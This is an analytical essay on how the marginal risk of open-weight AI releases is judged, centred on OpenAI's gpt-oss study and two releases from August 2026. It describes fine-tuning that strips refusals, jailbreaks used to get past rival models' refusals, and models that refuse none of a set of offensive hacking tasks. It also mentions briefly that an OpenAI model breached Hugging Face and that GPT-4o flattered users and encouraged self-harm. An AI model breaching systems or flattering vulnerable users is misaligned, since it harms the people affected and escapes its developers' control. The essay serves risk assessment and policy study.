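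Kapoor and colleagues say that the procedure is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for what is lost by withholding a model. It also covers only known kinds of misuse. They allow several baselines, including a hypothetical one in which the developer offers the same model only through its own service, but they warn against assuming that such a service would be safe. None of the six steps measures the combined effect of a series of releases.

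### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with a detailed study of their marginal risk. Developers of other open models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues thought refusal rates did not show what a determined attacker could do by training the model further, so they trained the larger gpt-oss model as an attacker would, using OpenAI's best training methods.

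#### Worst-case training

They first added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general tests such as GPQA stayed about the same. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it expert material, some of which a novice could not have assembled. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player must break into a program to find hidden text.

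They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. For biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" towards creating a known threat, so deciding whether a model is "High" is itself a judgement of marginal risk.

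#### Biology results

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Within noise of all three |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | About level with Kimi K2 |
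| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Significantly better than all three |

The fine-tuned model beat the experts only on the long-form questions, though the experts' scores are not all the same kind of average. The released version had scored zero on those questions because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model was one point better than o3 on practical knowledge and worse on the rest. That one-point difference probably means little, because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used a slightly different version of the model, put o3 first on practical knowledge.

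Wallace and colleagues reasonably concluded that some open model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most of the tests. The fourth test is an important exception. OpenAI had scientists write it from protocols they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, so memorised answers would help least on it. Both the released and the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on this test.

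SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, but OpenAI tested them and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had made its decision a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger advance over existing open-weight models.

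#### Hacking results

The released gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests, so training away its refusals had no effect there. Extra training on hacking tasks also helped little. The fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

Repeated attempts would help an attacker, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues fitted the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts with

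$$1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for the fact that a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker could make that many while searching public code in private, but they would probably attract attention on a live system.

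#### How the comparison affected the release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI investigated whether an attacker could train it up to the High level and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case training and concluded that even OpenAI's own methods had not brought the model to that level. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models and decided that the release would not be a significant advance. The comparison with existing models was only half of the case for release, since a model that reached the High level might have failed the first test even if every other open model was just as dangerous.

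OpenAI also asked the organisations METR and SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. It rejected a recommendation to measure how much an open model could fill the gaps left by closed models' refusals. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little because closed models hardly ever refused the tests, most of which use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is true of the tests, but it also means they could not measure how much gpt-oss would help someone whose actual requests a closed model would refuse.

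OpenAI did not draw this conclusion, but its study implies that tamper resistance on a single model can prevent no more than that model's marginal risk. Suppose gpt-oss had carried a perfect, unremovable safeguard against harmful biology requests. An attacker would have had to use the next best tools, $B$, so the safeguard would have prevented at most $r(B \cup \{M\}) - r(B)$, which is the marginal risk of releasing the model without it. If a model adds almost no risk, tamper resistance on that model alone would therefore prevent almost none.

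### Two releases in August 2026

#### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models for laptops, on 10 August 2026. In *Muse Glimmer* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave the 30-billion-parameter model a score of 35 on its general index. Two competing open models, Qwen3.6 27B and Ling 3.0 Flash, each scored 38. Meta's previous open release, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 14, and its best closed model, Muse Spark 1.2, which it already sold, scored 57.

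For someone who wants to run a model privately on a laptop, the right comparison is with other models of similar size, and Glimmer offered no general capability that they lacked. But a general index does not measure hazards, so a model with an average score could still be unusually good at biology or unusually willing to answer questions about it.

*Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, criticised US restrictions that benefit "foreign labs" in an essay published with the release. This is close to a baseline argument about countries. If foreign companies publish strong open models anyway, holding back American ones mainly changes whose models people use. That is a reasonable point about market share but a weaker one about safety, because American and foreign models may differ in what they refuse.

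Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Kimi K3 was already public and scored 60 on the same index, so Meta could have argued that a model scoring 57 would not be more capable than the best open model. The comparison would have been much less favourable to Meta before Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July.

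#### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3 a few days later. It announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, Axios reported.

How much GLM-5.3 added depends heavily on the baseline. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, gives Z.ai's own scores on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits.

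| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | GLM-5.3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4% | 30.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.2% | 22.2 points |
| GLM-5.3 | Open after the delay | 54.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% | −22.1 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | −23.6 points |

GLM-5.3 was a large step up from other open models but well behind closed ones. The release would have been hard to defend by the reasoning OpenAI applied to gpt-oss in biology. Companies restrict closed models' hacking ability to registered organisations, which weakens the argument Z.ai might have made that attackers could already use those models.

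Z.ai's delay is an example of what Casper and colleagues call staged deployment, in which a developer first gives partial access so it can look for unexpected uses and change its plans. In two weeks, security partners could find flaws that defenders then fix before attackers get the model. This is especially useful for widely used software, where one fix protects many people. But many organisations take much longer than two weeks to install a fix.

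The delay did little to make GLM-5.3 refuse harmful requests, and the model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks in later testing. Z.ai had also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the full model's weights were still pending, but the DeepLearning.AI article gives no figures for the smaller model's hacking ability.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded that open models with hacking skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai and has an interest in saying so. But the claim also makes it harder for OpenAI to cite open models as a reason to relax its own safeguards, which its rules allow it to do.

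### When a rival releases without safeguards

Leading developers publish frameworks that say which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is now in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. When OpenAI introduced that version, it explained that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions:

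- It would rigorously confirm that the risk had actually changed.
- It would acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It would assess whether the adjustment meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm, and go ahead only if it did not.
- It would "still keep safeguards at a level more protective".

The last condition seems to require that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's, which almost any safeguard would satisfy if the rival has published the weights of a model that refuses nothing. Public acknowledgement would let critics object, but only after the decision. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI would judge itself. An adjustment can meet this condition because the rival's model has already raised the risk, which makes OpenAI's added risk look small.

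Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI could reply that if anyone can download a model that does a dangerous task, keeping the same restrictions on a hosted model that does it no better would inconvenience legitimate users without stopping attackers. With the clause, OpenAI at least discloses in advance that it might loosen its restrictions, and an unwritten policy would be easier to change quietly.

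The clause may not last in this form. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, but in August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, one of OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, showing that a developer can also cause harm without publishing anything.

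The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July formally addresses rivals' conduct in an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports assess overall risk as well as marginal risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. A company that publishes both assessments can report that its own model adds little risk while the industry as a whole has become too dangerous, whereas an assessment of marginal risk alone would show only the former.

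In its report on the closed model Muse Spark, Meta compares the model with Meta's risk thresholds and with "model families of comparable capabilities". The comparison with other families is useful to readers, and would be a problem only if Meta treated a favorable result as a substitute for staying below the thresholds.

### Objections to the baseline

#### Small steps add up

Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than one percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, measured against the best open model available. In the invented example, that chance starts at 9%. After ten releases that each add one point, it is 19%, and no developer has broken the rule. In general, if each release may add up to $\epsilon$, then after $n$ releases

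$$r_n \le r_0 + n\epsilon,$$

which limits the pace but not the total.

Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open-weight releases could raise capabilities to high or critical levels without any clear jump, and said developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of their confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, so a model that is three points more dangerous could look the same as its predecessor, and five such releases in a row would add 15 points.

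A fixed reference point would solve most of this. Assessors could measure every release against what attackers could do on a particular date, or against search engines alone, and stop when the total passed a limit. The High level was a similar fixed limit in the gpt-oss decision, because it did not depend on what other open models could do. But OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases partly undoes that protection, because it makes the limit depend on the moving baseline if someone else releases a dangerous enough model first.

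Developers might reply that a fixed limit on one company does nothing if others ignore it. They would be right, and this is the main reason companies want these clauses. If every developer had to follow the limit, it would not need such a clause.

#### Every model can be redundant at once

OpenAI found that no single open model consistently beat the others on its biology tests. Each of the four developers' models therefore added little to what attackers could do with the other three. But attackers would have lost a good deal of capability if all four developers had withheld their models or made them fully tamper-resistant.

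If four equally capable open models each give an attacker a 9% chance of success, and search engines alone give 4%, removing any one model changes nothing, but removing all four lowers the chance by five percentage points. Each model's marginal risk, measured against the other three, is zero, so assessing the models separately would miss the five-point increase they cause together.

This is the strongest reply to the argument from substitutes, and it applies to tamper resistance as much as to release. A safeguard on one model may have almost no value today but become valuable once the other developers adopt it too. A developer could reasonably build one first to show that it works and make it easier for the others to follow. The reply fails if one capable developer does not adopt such safeguards, as is currently true of Z.ai for hacking.

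#### The bar for safeguards falls while capability rises

Releasing a weakly safeguarded model makes the next release easier to justify. Attackers already have the first model's capabilities, so a new model of the same ability adds less risk. The first release also lowers the standard of safety that a developer has to beat. A company whose model refuses half of all requests for exploits can point out that GLM-5.3 refused none in Irregular's tests.

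A release decision should give more weight to comparisons of capability than to comparisons of refusal rates, because marginal risk depends on whether the new model offers attackers something that existing models do not. A stronger model usually does, even with mediocre safeguards. An attacker who already has GLM-5.3 gains nothing from a weaker model that also complies, but would gain a lot from a stronger model that refuses only half the time.

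#### A compliant baseline may be less capable

The baseline should be what an attacker can actually use, and the most compliant open model is often not the strongest. In the notation used earlier, $R$ is the capability of the best model that complies as released, and $O$ is that of the best open model overall. A new compliant model with capability between $R$ and $O$ raises $R$, which gives more capability to anyone who can't or won't tamper. An assessor who uses $O$ as the baseline while the developer's safeguards on that model still hold will miss this increase.

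This mistake is small now because stripping safeguards takes little effort and stripped copies appear within days, so attackers can reach $O$. It would become serious if tamper resistance worked. A new release with minimal safety training would then carry much higher marginal risk, because attackers could no longer use stripped copies of stronger models instead. An assessor would have to check both which models exist and which of them still have working safeguards.

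Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past the other open models' refusals on the one biology test where refusals were common. Their baseline is therefore closer to what a competent attacker could get from those models than to what an ordinary downloader would get.

#### Unlike tests

The gpt-oss comparison was also uneven. Several gpt-oss versions could browse the web, but the three rival models in OpenAI's tests could not. Only gpt-oss went through worst-case training, so the study underestimates what an attacker could get from the rivals. Wallace and colleagues argue that most of these differences favour their own model and so overstate the marginal risk. This strengthens their conclusion, because a rival that came out ahead despite these disadvantages probably is ahead.

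The same unevenness would mislead in the other direction. If a developer tested its own model as released and compared it with a rival fine-tuned for harm, its release would look harmless. Readers should check which model received more effort before accepting a claim that a release adds little risk.

Some comparisons use the wrong model. The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that alarm about open models may be exaggerated, citing the government test in which Kimi K3, July's best open model, failed to run code on any of 41 ExploitBench targets. But the same article reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3, August's best open model, scores 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on that benchmark. The government test is therefore weak evidence about the risk from GLM-5.3.

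#### Nobody can withdraw a model

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If researchers later discover a dangerous ability in an open model, the ability is already part of the baseline. Releasing a safer version does not remove the earlier one, and some users kept Stable Diffusion 1.5 after a safer version came out.

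A developer who underestimates an open model's marginal risk therefore cannot undo the release, while one who overestimates it can still publish later. This favours waiting when the evidence is unclear, as Z.ai did for two weeks, because the drawbacks of delay are temporary.

The baseline set by available models can only rise, but the harm a given model can do may fall. Defenders fix the flaws an old model can exploit and get better at detecting its methods. GLM-5.2 will find fewer unpatched flaws in a well-maintained browser in 2028 than it did in 2026. Phishing text and biological knowledge do not become outdated in the same way, although better mail filters and controls on laboratory materials can make them less useful.

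### What a useless safeguard costs

All the objections above favour caution, but safeguards also have drawbacks. If attackers can easily switch to another model, a safeguard mostly affects legitimate users who prefer the model for other reasons. The drawbacks include refusals of harmless questions, lower mathematics scores after extra safety training, and an American model declining to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in. Kapoor and colleagues also mention research that needs models without filters, such as a study that simulated how people behave online, including their abusive comments.

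Safeguards against exploit work can also hurt defenders. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.ai was promoting its new model when it gave these figures, but if even a fraction of the reported flaws are real, a safeguard that made GLM-5.3 refuse all work on exploits would have left many of them for someone else to find.

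OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology-related data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as they would have expected without the filter. The filter apparently provided little protection, but it also didn't harm legitimate users. Other teams have had more success with filtering, so this result may be specific to OpenAI's filter.

Let $A$ be the number of attempts at misuse, $\Delta$ the drop in the success rate that a safeguard causes, $H$ the harm from one success, $N$ the number of legitimate users and $c$ the cost to each. The safeguard is worth having if

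$$A\,\Delta\,H > N\,c.$$

Suppose a safeguard costs each of a million users one dollar in wasted time, and attackers make 100 attempts in which it lowers their chance of success by one percentage point. It prevents one success on average, so it is worthwhile only if that success would cause more than $1 million of harm. A phishing campaign would rarely cause that much, but a released pathogen could do thousands of times more damage.

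By the same inequality, developers can't settle the matter by showing that $\Delta$ is small for their own model. When $H$ is very large, even a tiny $\Delta$ may justify the cost. And when $\Delta$ is small only because other developers have left their models unprotected, those developers could change it.
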